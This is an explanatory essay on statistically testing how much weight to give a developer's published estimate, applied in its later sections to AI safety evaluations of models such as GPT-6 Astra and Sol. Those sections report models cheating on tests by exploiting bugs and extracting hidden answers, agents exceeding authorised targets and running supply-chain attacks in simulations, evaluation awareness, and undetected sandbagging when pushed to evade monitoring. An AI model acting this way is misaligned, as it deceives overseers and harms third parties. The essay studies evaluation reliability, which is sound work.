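A slope of zero means the company's weight is right on average. A positive slope means the company relies too little on the developer's figure, and a negative slope means it relies too much. A company that always gives the two estimates equal weight (w = 0.5) has a slope of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. When the developer's figure is 10 points below the company's own estimate, the company's final estimate will be 3 points too low on average.

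The company can run this test without knowing either error variance, and the errors can be correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the covariance becomes s_x² − ρ·s_x·s_y and the variance of the gap changes to match, so the first slope is still the best weight.

The penalty for a wrong weight is the squared slope times the variance of the gap, here 0.09 × 20 = 1.8. If the slope is below −w*, the company would have been more accurate without the figure. That is the case here, because the slope is −0.3 and −w* is −0.2. The company can estimate w* from the same records by regressing the truth minus its own estimate on the gap.

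The line should have an intercept, which absorbs any constant bias. Suppose the developer's figures are on average 5 points too low and the company hasn't corrected for this. With an intercept, the slope is still −0.3. Without one, it becomes about −0.41, because the test then compares the company's weight with 0.09, the best weight for the uncorrected figure.

### How many cases the test needs

A common standard is to collect enough cases for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. By the normal approximation, the number of cases is

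n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × residual variance / (slope² × variance of the gap)

The residual variance is the error variance that remains even at the best weight (3.2 in the example) plus the variance of any error in measuring the truth. If the company knows the truth exactly, detecting a slope of −0.3 takes about 14 cases. If it measures the truth with a standard error of 4 points, the residual variance rises to 19.2, and detecting the same slope takes about 84 cases.

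| Applied weight | Slope | Cases if the truth is exact | Cases if the truth has a standard error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | 32 | 189 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 126 | 754 |
| 0.36 | −0.16 | 50 | 295 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 32 | 189 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 14 | 84 |

The approximation is a little optimistic for the smallest samples, so 16 or 17 cases would be safer than 14. The numbers also hold only if the company uses the same weight every time. If its weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, it needs about 24 cases instead of 14, and it should use standard errors that allow the scatter to grow with the gap.

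With four releases a year, 84 cases would take 21 years. The company would need only about 32 cases if it measured the truth more accurately, by covering 336 real conversations in each follow-up check instead of 84. But this would raise the total from 7,056 conversations to 10,752, so a company with many products would do better to run a small check on each.

The company needs many more cases to show that it would have been better off ignoring the published figure than to show that its weight is too high. To test whether ignoring the figure would have been better, it can subtract the midpoint of its own estimate and its final estimate from the truth, then regress the result on the gap. The slope is w* − w/2, which is negative exactly when the weight is above break-even. At a weight of 0.5 the slope is only −0.05, so the test takes about 500 cases if the truth is known exactly and about 3,000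 with the noisier measure of it.

The recipient doesn't need to wait for that answer, since the remedy is the same. Adding the slope to the applied weight estimates the best weight, here 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. With 14 exact cases, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.11. Using the estimated weight would typically add about 0.2 to the expected squared error, far less than the 1.8 that the weight of 0.5 adds.

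### Tests on professional forecasters

Outsiders rarely know what a forecaster believed before seeing the published figures, but they can run the test using the final forecast instead. They replace the original gap with the published figure minus the final forecast, which equals the original gap multiplied by 1 − w. The slope becomes (w* − w)/(1 − w), which has the same sign as before. For a company that splits the difference, the slope is −0.6.

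*Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* (Chen and Jiang, 2005) applied this method to more than 1.3 million forecasts of American companies' quarterly earnings. The public figure was the consensus, an average of other analysts' earlier forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The slope was 0.19, so analysts on average gave the consensus too little weight. By the formula, they gave their private information about 1.2 times its best weight.

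This average combined two very different slopes, 0.75 when analysts' forecasts were above the consensus and −0.14 when they were below it. Analysts gave too much weight to whichever of the two sources was more favourable to the company. Chen and Jiang checked that constant optimism could not explain this. It would change the intercepts rather than the slopes, but the intercepts were nearly the same in both groups, at about 13 cents a share.

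A recipient should also run the test separately for figures above and below its own estimate. The company under commercial pressure, which used a weight of 0.4 for lower figures and ignored higher ones, would have an overall slope of zero, but separate slopes of −0.2 for lower figures and +0.2 for higher ones. The only sign of the problem in the single regression would be an intercept of about 0.7 points.

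Chen and Jiang also used a simpler test, which counts how often the truth falls on each side of the final forecast and ignores the size of the error. If a forecaster weights the evidence well, the two sides should come up equally often. If a company averages its own estimate and the published figure equally, the truth would fall on the side of its own estimate about 70% of the time. This test needs about 44 cases, compared with 14 for the regression, but a few enormous errors can't dominate it. Among the analysts, forecasts above the consensus were too far from it 67% of the time, compared with only 41% for forecasts below it.

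A large number of cases can make such evidence look stronger than it is. When an unexpected event hits an industry, many forecasts err in the same direction. Chen and Jiang therefore treated all forecasts for one industry in one quarter as a cluster, which left roughly 4,500 clusters. Similarly, a company that assesses ten products against one developer report doesn't have ten independent cases.

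A published forecast may also differ from what the forecaster believes. Chen and Jiang found that analysts overweighted favourable information more when their employers later underwrote securities for the company they covered, and that the distortion almost disappeared in the last month before the results came out, when errors are probably most memorable. They think incentives explain more of the misweighting than overconfidence does. A company that wants to test its judgement should use the estimates it acts on, since those it shows customers may serve other purposes.

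Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, used a similar regression to look for over-reliance on an official figure. They studied professional forecasts of monthly American statistics, such as retail sales and consumer prices, and asked whether these stayed too close to the values in recent months. In their model, a forecast is a mixture of the forecaster's best prediction, with a share λ, and the recent average, with a share 1 − λ. The best prediction already makes proper use of past values, so any share above zero for the recent average is excess weight. They regressed the forecast's error, actual minus forecast, on forecast minus recent average. The slope should be

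γ = (1 − λ)/λ

For instance, a γ of 0.25 would mean an excess weight of 0.2. Campbell and Sharpe found significant anchoring of this kind across a broad range of statistics.

Older tests measured only whether forecasts were too cautious in general. Campbell and Sharpe cite an estimate that forecasts of durable goods orders would have been more accurate if the predicted departures from average growth had been 62% larger. That result doesn't show what holds the forecasts back, whereas the anchoring test identifies a particular figure. Campbell and Sharpe note that forecasters may have had professional reasons to stay close to that figure. The bond market seems to have corrected for the anchoring, because interest rates responded only to the part of each surprise that could not have been predicted from it.

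These regressions are closely related to what economists call forecast-encompassing tests. In *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998) define one forecast as encompassing another if it should receive all the weight when the two are combined. The company can test either of its estimates this way. If its own estimate encompasses the published figure, the best weight on the figure is zero. If its final estimate does, the company has already extracted everything useful from the figure. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) explains that a forecast with a weight of zero contains no useful information that its rival lacks. Such a forecast may still be fairly accurate, as the developer's figure would be at an error correlation of 0.5.

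If the record is short, a test result showing no value in the published figure is only weak evidence that it has none. If the true best weight is 0.2, the company needs about 32 exact cases for an 80% chance of showing that the weight is above zero. Harvey and colleagues also found that the standard regression test is unreliable when the errors are not normally distributed, so a company whose records contain a few very large misses should also run the sign test.

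### When the truth never becomes known

If the company doesn't know the true values, it can estimate the best weight for the published figure from how widely its own and the published estimates have disagreed in the past, provided it knows its own error variance and the errors are independent. If the estimated best weight is 0.2 and the pooled applied weight is 0.5, the company probably relies on the figure too much.

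Studies of advice often lack such a benchmark. *Context of advice* points out that many experiments report how much weight people gave advice but not how much they should have given it, so a high weight doesn't show over-reliance. Studies of reliance on advice from AI and other software have the same problem. In a stock-forecasting experiment by Önkal and colleagues, people gave the same advice less weight when told it came from a statistical model instead of a human expert. This shows that the stated source mattered, but not which group was closer to the right weight. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt avoided the problem by telling people that the advice came from a random number generator. The best weight was then zero, so any weight was too much. People still gave these numbers about as much weight as advice from humans who weren't labelled as highly expert.

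The company can also measure the weight it applies by withholding the published figure from some assessors at random. Suppose 20 people assess the same product independently, and the company shows the developer's 10% to only ten of them. The average estimate is 18% among those who don't see it and 14% among those who do. The average weight on the published figure is then (14 − 18)/(10 − 18) = 0.5. If the assessors' own estimates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of this weight is about 0.06. Contamination can't distort the result because nobody has to report what they would have thought without the figure.

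Withholding the figure is much less useful for comparing accuracy, even if the truth later becomes known. The expected squared error would be 4 without the figure and 5 when the figure gets a weight of 0.5, but individual squared errors vary so widely that the company would need about 640 cases in each group to detect the difference reliably. The company would learn much more by running the regression on the same records.

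The company can calculate the best weight exactly in a trial where it knows how noisy each signal is. It could take an old product with many thousands of graded conversations and draw one random sample of 336 and another of 84. It would give an assessor the rate in each sample, label the larger sample the company's test and the smaller one the published figure, and ask for a final estimate. The best weight for the published figure is 84/420, or 0.2. If assessors give it an average weight of 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.2, about a dozen trials would be enough to show that they rely on it too much.

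The company can test whether assessors respond enough to noise by changing the size of the second sample. The weight on that sample should rise to 0.5 when both samples have 336 conversations, and to 0.8 when the second has 1,344. The company can also attach the developer's name to a randomly chosen half of the second samples. Because the assessors know the sample sizes, any extra weight on the named samples is due to the developer's standing. Such an effect is plausible, since in one experiment in *Context of advice*, people who paid for advice gave it more weight than people who got the same advice free through a coin flip.

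In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) ran known-noise checks on two language models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models forecast how far companies' earnings would differ from analysts' expectations, using anonymous financial records and a fictional research note with its own forecast. Shimao gave the models the same record with an unfavourable note and then, in a fresh session, with a favourable one. A model's applied weight is the change in its forecast divided by the change in the note's forecast. This method doesn't require the model's own estimate. It suits software better than people because software can start again with no memory of the first note.

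In 20 of these records, Shimao doubled the note's stated standard error from 0.7 to 1.4. Both models gave the note less weight in every record, with an average fall of 0.20 for GPT-5.2 and 0.31 for GPT-6.1 Sol. In a separate set of 50 records, the weight on the more precise note was about 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.71 for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the models started from similar weights here, the correct falls would have been about 0.32 and 0.33. GPT-6.1 Sol would then have reduced its weight by almost the right amount, and GPT-5.2 by too little, as people tend to do.

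Shimao also set the models a purely numerical task. The unknown quantity had a variance of 1, each public observation of it had a standard error of 1.5, and the research estimate had a standard error of 0.7. The best weight on the research estimate is 0.67 with no public observations, 0.52 with two and 0.24 with twelve. Both models matched these weights almost exactly. Good results on such a task may not carry over to realistic records, where nobody states how informative the rest of the evidence is. A company's trials should therefore resemble its assessors' normal work.

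### What can mislead these tests

Contaminating the company's own estimate does the most damage when the truth is unknown. Suppose the company always moves its "own" estimate two fifths of the way to the developer's figure before recording it. The variance of the recorded gaps then falls from 20 to 7.2. If the company subtracts its own variance of 4, it will attribute only 3.2 to the developer and calculate a best weight of 0.56 for the developer's figure. Its records show an applied weight of 0.2, so it will conclude that it relies on the developer far too little, when its real weight is 0.52. The regression on the truth still correctly shows over-reliance, with a slope of about −0.53.

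The test can also mislead if the company learns the true rate in only some cases. Choosing which cases to follow up from the two estimates alone does little harm, because the slope stays the same when the errors are normally distributed and nothing else is known about the rate. But suppose the company learns the true rate only when complaints show that its final estimate was too low. For a company with a weight of 0.5, the slope in those cases would be about −0.14 instead of −0.3. The company would seem less reliant on the figure than it is, and would need more cases to detect any problem. It can avoid this by choosing cases for follow-up at random, or at least before it knows how they turned out.

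Checking the truth with the authority's own method causes a more serious problem. Random error in the measured truth only increases the number of cases needed, but error shared with the published figure changes the slope. Suppose the company measures the truth using the developer's prompts and grading program. If the measured truth has a standard error of 4 points and its error has a correlation of 0.5 with the developer's, the covariance is 8, which adds 8/20 = 0.4 to the slope. The slope rises from −0.3 to +0.1, so the company would wrongly conclude that it should rely on the developer even more.

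Using the company's own method biases the test in the opposite direction. If the same measured truth instead has a correlation of 0.5 with the company's error, the slope falls by 0.2, and a company that already uses the best weight would appear to rely too much on the developer. The follow-up should use a method that neither party used for its estimate, such as having outside reviewers read a random sample of real conversations.

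Old records can also give the wrong answer if the noise has changed. Suppose the developer improves its tests halfway through the record, cutting the variance of its figures from 16 to 4 and raising the best weight from 0.2 to 0.5. A company that has used 0.5 throughout relied on the developer too much before the change but has the right weight now. A line fitted to the whole record has a slope of about −0.21, which would lead the company to lower a weight that is already correct. If the company knows when the tests changed, it can fit separate lines before and after that date, although each will rest on fewer cases.

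## Published safety evaluations of AI models

An AI developer may release only a few models a year, so a company that relies on the regression test could wait a long time for an answer. Meanwhile, the company can judge how noisy the developer's figure is from how the developer tested. A developer has access to its model that no customer has, and it usually runs many more tests, so it can know very precisely how often the model misbehaves under test conditions. But the company needs the rate among its own customers, and the developer's figure may well be a noisier estimate of that rate than the company's own.

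The developer's figure can differ from the company's rate because of sampling, the test set-up, a mismatch between the test and the company's setting, and the developer's incentives. If the developer's 10% comes from 10,000 conversations, its sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, or a variance of 0.09. If the company assigns standard deviations of 2 points to the error from the set-up, 3 to the mismatch and 1.7 to incentives, and all these errors are independent, the variances add up to about 16, as in the running example. Increasing the sample to 100,000 conversations would leave the best weight at about 0.2. Removing the mismatch, if the company could do so, would reduce the variance to about 7 and raise the best weight to 0.36.

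Recent published results give some idea of how large such errors can be. Some concern capability (what a model can do), and others concern safety (how often it does something harmful or forbidden). The capability results show how an error arises, but the size of that error in percentage points doesn't apply to a safety rate.

### Sampling

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran a safety simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report published with the model, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts were 34 and 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket. Astra's rate is therefore about 6 flags per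 10,000 tasks. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 9, which is very precise for such a rare event.

Outside bodies often have far fewer runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 122 runs of a cybersecurity test after it discovered that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations. It found actions beyond the limits of the test in 1 of the 35 runs that used Sol, or 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from below 0.1% to about 15%.

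A reported failure rate of zero means little without the number of runs. If a model never fails in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%.

### Test set-up

Results also depend on the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a capability test in which models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

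ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the other to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. A company that knows which harness is closer to its own product can use that harness's score. If it thinks each is equally likely to match its product, its best guess is 81.3%, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points, and running more games would not reduce that uncertainty.

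OpenAI had already argued that the standard harness understated what its models could do. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the changed settings in its own products, so the higher score is probably the better guide for customers who also use them.

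Scoring rules can matter even more than the harness. METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human (METR, 2026). Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, the estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). When it excluded those attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400). When it counted them as successes, the estimate was above 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

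Set-up affects safety results in a similar way. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a test on computer tasks that OpenAI selected because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. Sol failed 22.0% of the time on its own and 4.3% with Auto-review, a safeguard that can block an agent's actions. Astra failed 2.4% of the time on its own and 1.8% with Auto-review. Switching from Sol to Astra therefore reduces the failure rate by 19.6 points without the safeguard, but a company that already uses Auto-review should expect it to fall by only 2.5 points on such tasks.

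| Result | What it concerns | One set-up or scoring rule | Another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Capability | 62.7% (standard harness) | 99.9% (harness with OpenAI's features) |
| Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games | Capability | 13.3% (standard harness) | 38.3% (two settings changed) |
| Sol's time horizon | Capability | 11.3 hours (cheating fails) | Over 270 hours (cheating succeeds) |
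| Sol's failures on computer tasks | Safety | 22.0% (no Auto-review) | 4.3% (with Auto-review) |
| Astra's failures on computer tasks | Safety | 2.4% (no Auto-review) | 1.8% (with Auto-review) |

Developers also make plain mistakes. OpenAI misconfigured HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, and corrected its results on 22 September, 19 days after publishing Astra's system card.

### Mismatch with the company's setting

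A developer can run a safety test correctly and still not measure the risk that another company needs to estimate. OpenAI built one of the main safety tests in Astra's system card from difficult conversations that its existing models had not handled well. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use, and it runs the test without the extra safeguards in its products. The rates are useful for comparing models on the same hard cases, but a company with ordinary customers would probably overestimate its own risk if it used one of them as its estimate.

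If the developer published separate results for each type of conversation, the company could correct for part of the mismatch. Suppose three quarters of the developer's prompts were ordinary questions, with a rate of 4%, and the rest were hostile ones, with a rate of 28%, which gives the overall 10%. If only half of the company's conversations are ordinary, the developer's results imply a rate of 16% for the company, much closer to the 18% in the company's own test. Differences within each type would remain, but the company could give the adjusted figure more weight than the original 10%.

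Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe the same problem with self-driving cars. Firms that tested cars in California had to report their mileage and how often the automated system disengaged. Each firm chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, so a low disengagement rate could reflect easy roads rather than a good system. Lin and colleagues argue that comparing such systems requires specifying the conditions and counting the opportunities for failure. For the company, this means asking which users and tasks the developer's 10% covers, and whether that figure is a share of conversations, answers or attempts.

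### Incentives

OpenAI's announcement gives each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, the amount of computing a model uses to think. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels. With OpenAI's features, the scores averaged 98.3%, so picking the best score added only 1.6 points. With the standard harness, the average was 44.7%, and picking the best score would have added 18 points. At low effort with that harness, Astra scored 17.5%, and the run cost more than the one at maximum effort.

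The choice of comparison can also matter. OpenAI's table lists Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, but Sol ran on the standard harness, while a footnote explains that Astra ran with different settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that this comparison spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage, which left out the caveat. With the standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

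A developer may also have some control over what an outside evaluator publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR understood the review to be only a check for confidential information, and changed none of its conclusions as a result. But METR points out that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. A right like this can bias what readers see even if every published statement is true.

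None of these examples isolates the effect of incentives. OpenAI may have preferred its own harness because it makes Astra look better, because it is closer to what customers use, or both. OpenAI also publishes results that don't help it sell the model, such as its finding that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. The company's allowance of 1.7 points for incentives is therefore little more than a guess, though it has better evidence for its allowances for set-up and mismatch.

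### When an outside body tests for the same thing

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra exceeds its authority, and their results ranked Astra and Sol in opposite order. OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none. Three and a half weeks after the launch, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks compromise software that other people rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (TNW, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

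Both safety results can be right because the scenarios were different. OpenAI designed its test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A developer that has just had such an incident will naturally work on that kind of failure, and a model can improve on it without improving as much elsewhere. OpenAI revised the system card six days after the launch to clarify how this test relates to training. It added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

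A company can't get its own rate by averaging 0% and 29.2%, because its product may resemble one of these scenarios or neither. Two scenarios are also too few to show how much rates vary across scenarios in general. But the reversal shows that switching scenarios can change which model looks safer, so the company should treat a rate from one scenario as a very noisy estimate of the rate in any other.

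METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. But according to The Decoder, AISI found cheating in 12.6% of Sol's runs on cybersecurity tests and in 14.1% of runs by an older model, GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs. If Sol had a similar number, the 1.5-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance alone could explain why AISI did not rank Sol highest.

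### Errors that the company's own test shares

Companies often check a developer's score by running the same public benchmark, so any faults in the benchmark affect both results. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that others switch to a newer coding test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing the test's 731 public tasks.

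OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of a coding benchmark. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced software engineers classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Some tasks reject correct solutions because their tests check for details that the instructions don't mention, while others accept incomplete solutions.

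The best models had reached 80.3% on the coding benchmark that OpenAI found to be roughly 30% broken. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn only 70 points, so at least 10 of the best models' points must have come from broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A company that ran the benchmark itself would probably get a score close to OpenAI's, but the agreement would be weak evidence of how well the model writes code.

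Automated graders can create the same problem in safety tests, because a company and a developer may both use a language model to decide which answers are harmful. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, warn that two models can agree with each other and still disagree with an expert. In their study of AI answers about the news, graders built from experts' reasoning matched the experts' ratings of source quality much better than leading models without special calibration did. Several of the researchers work for a company that builds such graders, and they did not study harmful answers, so their results only suggest how large the problem might be in safety tests.

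Suppose a shared grader adds the same error, with a variance of 9, to both estimates in the running example. The best weight on the developer's figure is still 0.2, because the shared error cancels out of the gap between the estimates. But the variance of the combined estimate is 9 + 3.2 = 12.2. The company will think its standard error is about 1.8 points when it is about 3.5.

More testing with the same grader would barely help. If the company ran 1,344 conversations instead of 336, the variance would fall only to about 9.9. If it instead had experts grade 84 new conversations without error and combined the result with its existing results, the variance would fall to about 6.9, a reduction more than twice as large.

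A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. METR observed substantial situational awareness in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but its post gives no rate. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests on Astra. It also found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra does so without being asked.

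If the true rate of harmful answers is 16%, and the model recognises a quarter of test conversations as tests and answers all of those safely, the measured rate will be 12%. If the company writes test prompts like the developer's, both estimates will be about 4 points too low on average, and comparing them will not reveal the bias. The bias adds 16 to the expected squared error of the combined estimate, five times its variance of 3.2. The company can avoid this bias in its own estimate by grading a random sample of real conversations, which contain no test to recognise. Evaluation awareness would then affect only the developer's figure, so the company should give that figure less weight.

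METR says this problem could get worse if future models misbehave much less in tests, because evaluators will have to work out whether the models have improved or have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional evaluation before release can't settle that question, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. In Sol's case, METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it, since more serious tendencies would probably have come to light too.

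Outside evaluators may also rely on the developer's evidence. METR based its conclusion that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A company that treated this conclusion and OpenAI's scores as two independent sources would count some evidence twice.

### What users and regulators receive

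Customers usually see a system card and a launch announcement. Regulators may also receive a safety framework, which is the developer's plan for identifying and managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarises the legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets obligations for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework.

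A customer can learn little from a developer's safety framework about how noisy a published rate is. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A framework that combined the best practices of every developer would have scored 54%. They assessed written commitments, so a low score doesn't prove that a developer tests badly. But they found that vague wording such as "may consider" makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a developer has kept its commitments.

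Google DeepMind has published a more detailed document called a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, the company argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The company says that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its situation to cause such harm, and that tests show Gemini lacks at least one of these.

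*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on the developer's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities those tasks tested in actual use. The reviewers were distinguishing precision about a test from precision about a user's setting, though in words rather than variances.

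Much of the information they found missing would help a recipient judge the mismatch. The safety case did not define severe harm or specify whether the "model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards. It covered internal use but did not specify which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model or how the company would oversee them. It also did not rule out that Gemini had deliberately underperformed on the tests.

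The review took six people about four person-months in total, with little input from Google DeepMind. Few customers could do the same for every release. Barrett and colleagues also praise the developer for publishing its tests and an unusually explicit argument, because they could not have found these gaps otherwise. They advise reviewers to assess some questions themselves before reading the developer's assessment, much as the company should record its own estimate first.

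### The case for relying on the developer

For rare and serious failures, the company's own test is usually the noisier estimate. If Astra's rate of about 6 serious flags per 10,000 tasks also applied to the company's product, a test of 336 conversations would find no such failures about 81% of the time. Finding none would rule out only rates above about 0.9%. Even if mismatch could make the company's true rate three times higher or lower than OpenAI's, that rate would be between about 0.02% and 0.19%. The company should rely mostly on the developer's figure and use its own test mainly to look for failures that are much more common in its product than that figure suggests.

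Developers also have evidence that nobody else can collect. OpenAI gave METR access that ordinary customers don't get, to Sol's raw reasoning and to a version called "railfree", and told METR about incidents inside OpenAI. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about the self-driving car company Waymo, whose mileage records let researchers compare crash rates over 7.14 million miles. Public incident reports alone would not have been enough for this comparison. Lin and colleagues want developers to be open about their data and methods, and others to repeat the analysis where possible.

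An independent evaluation doesn't necessarily have a better set-up. In the AISI tests that led to the incident review, AISI switched off the model's cybersecurity classifiers to measure its underlying ability. OpenAI notes that AISI also did not tell the agents explicitly how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause of the incident. Such tests show what a model might do without some of its protections, but they may be a poor guide to what a customer will see.

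Goldfarb and colleagues argue that developers can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies can't audit their own accounts. This is a good reason to want outside checks, but it doesn't imply giving a developer's published estimate zero weight, and the developer's bias may matter less than the sampling error in a small independent test. For a common failure that depends heavily on what customers ask, a company using the model has reason to give its own estimate more weight, because it can measure the rate with a few hundred real conversations.

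### Whether customers test less after a system card appears

In theory, a company that can read the developer's figure for free has a reason to run a smaller test than it otherwise would. None of these evaluations and reviews measures whether companies do this after a developer publishes a system card. People have repeated the 99.9% figure without its caveat, but that doesn't show that anyone cancelled a test because of it.

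To measure how a system card affects customers' own testing, researchers could ask a developer to give all its customers a new model at once but delay the system card by a few weeks for a randomly chosen half. They could then compare how many conversations each group had tested before the second group received the card. Comparing testing before and after publication would not isolate the card's effect, because the card usually arrives with a new model, which itself gives customers a reason to test more.
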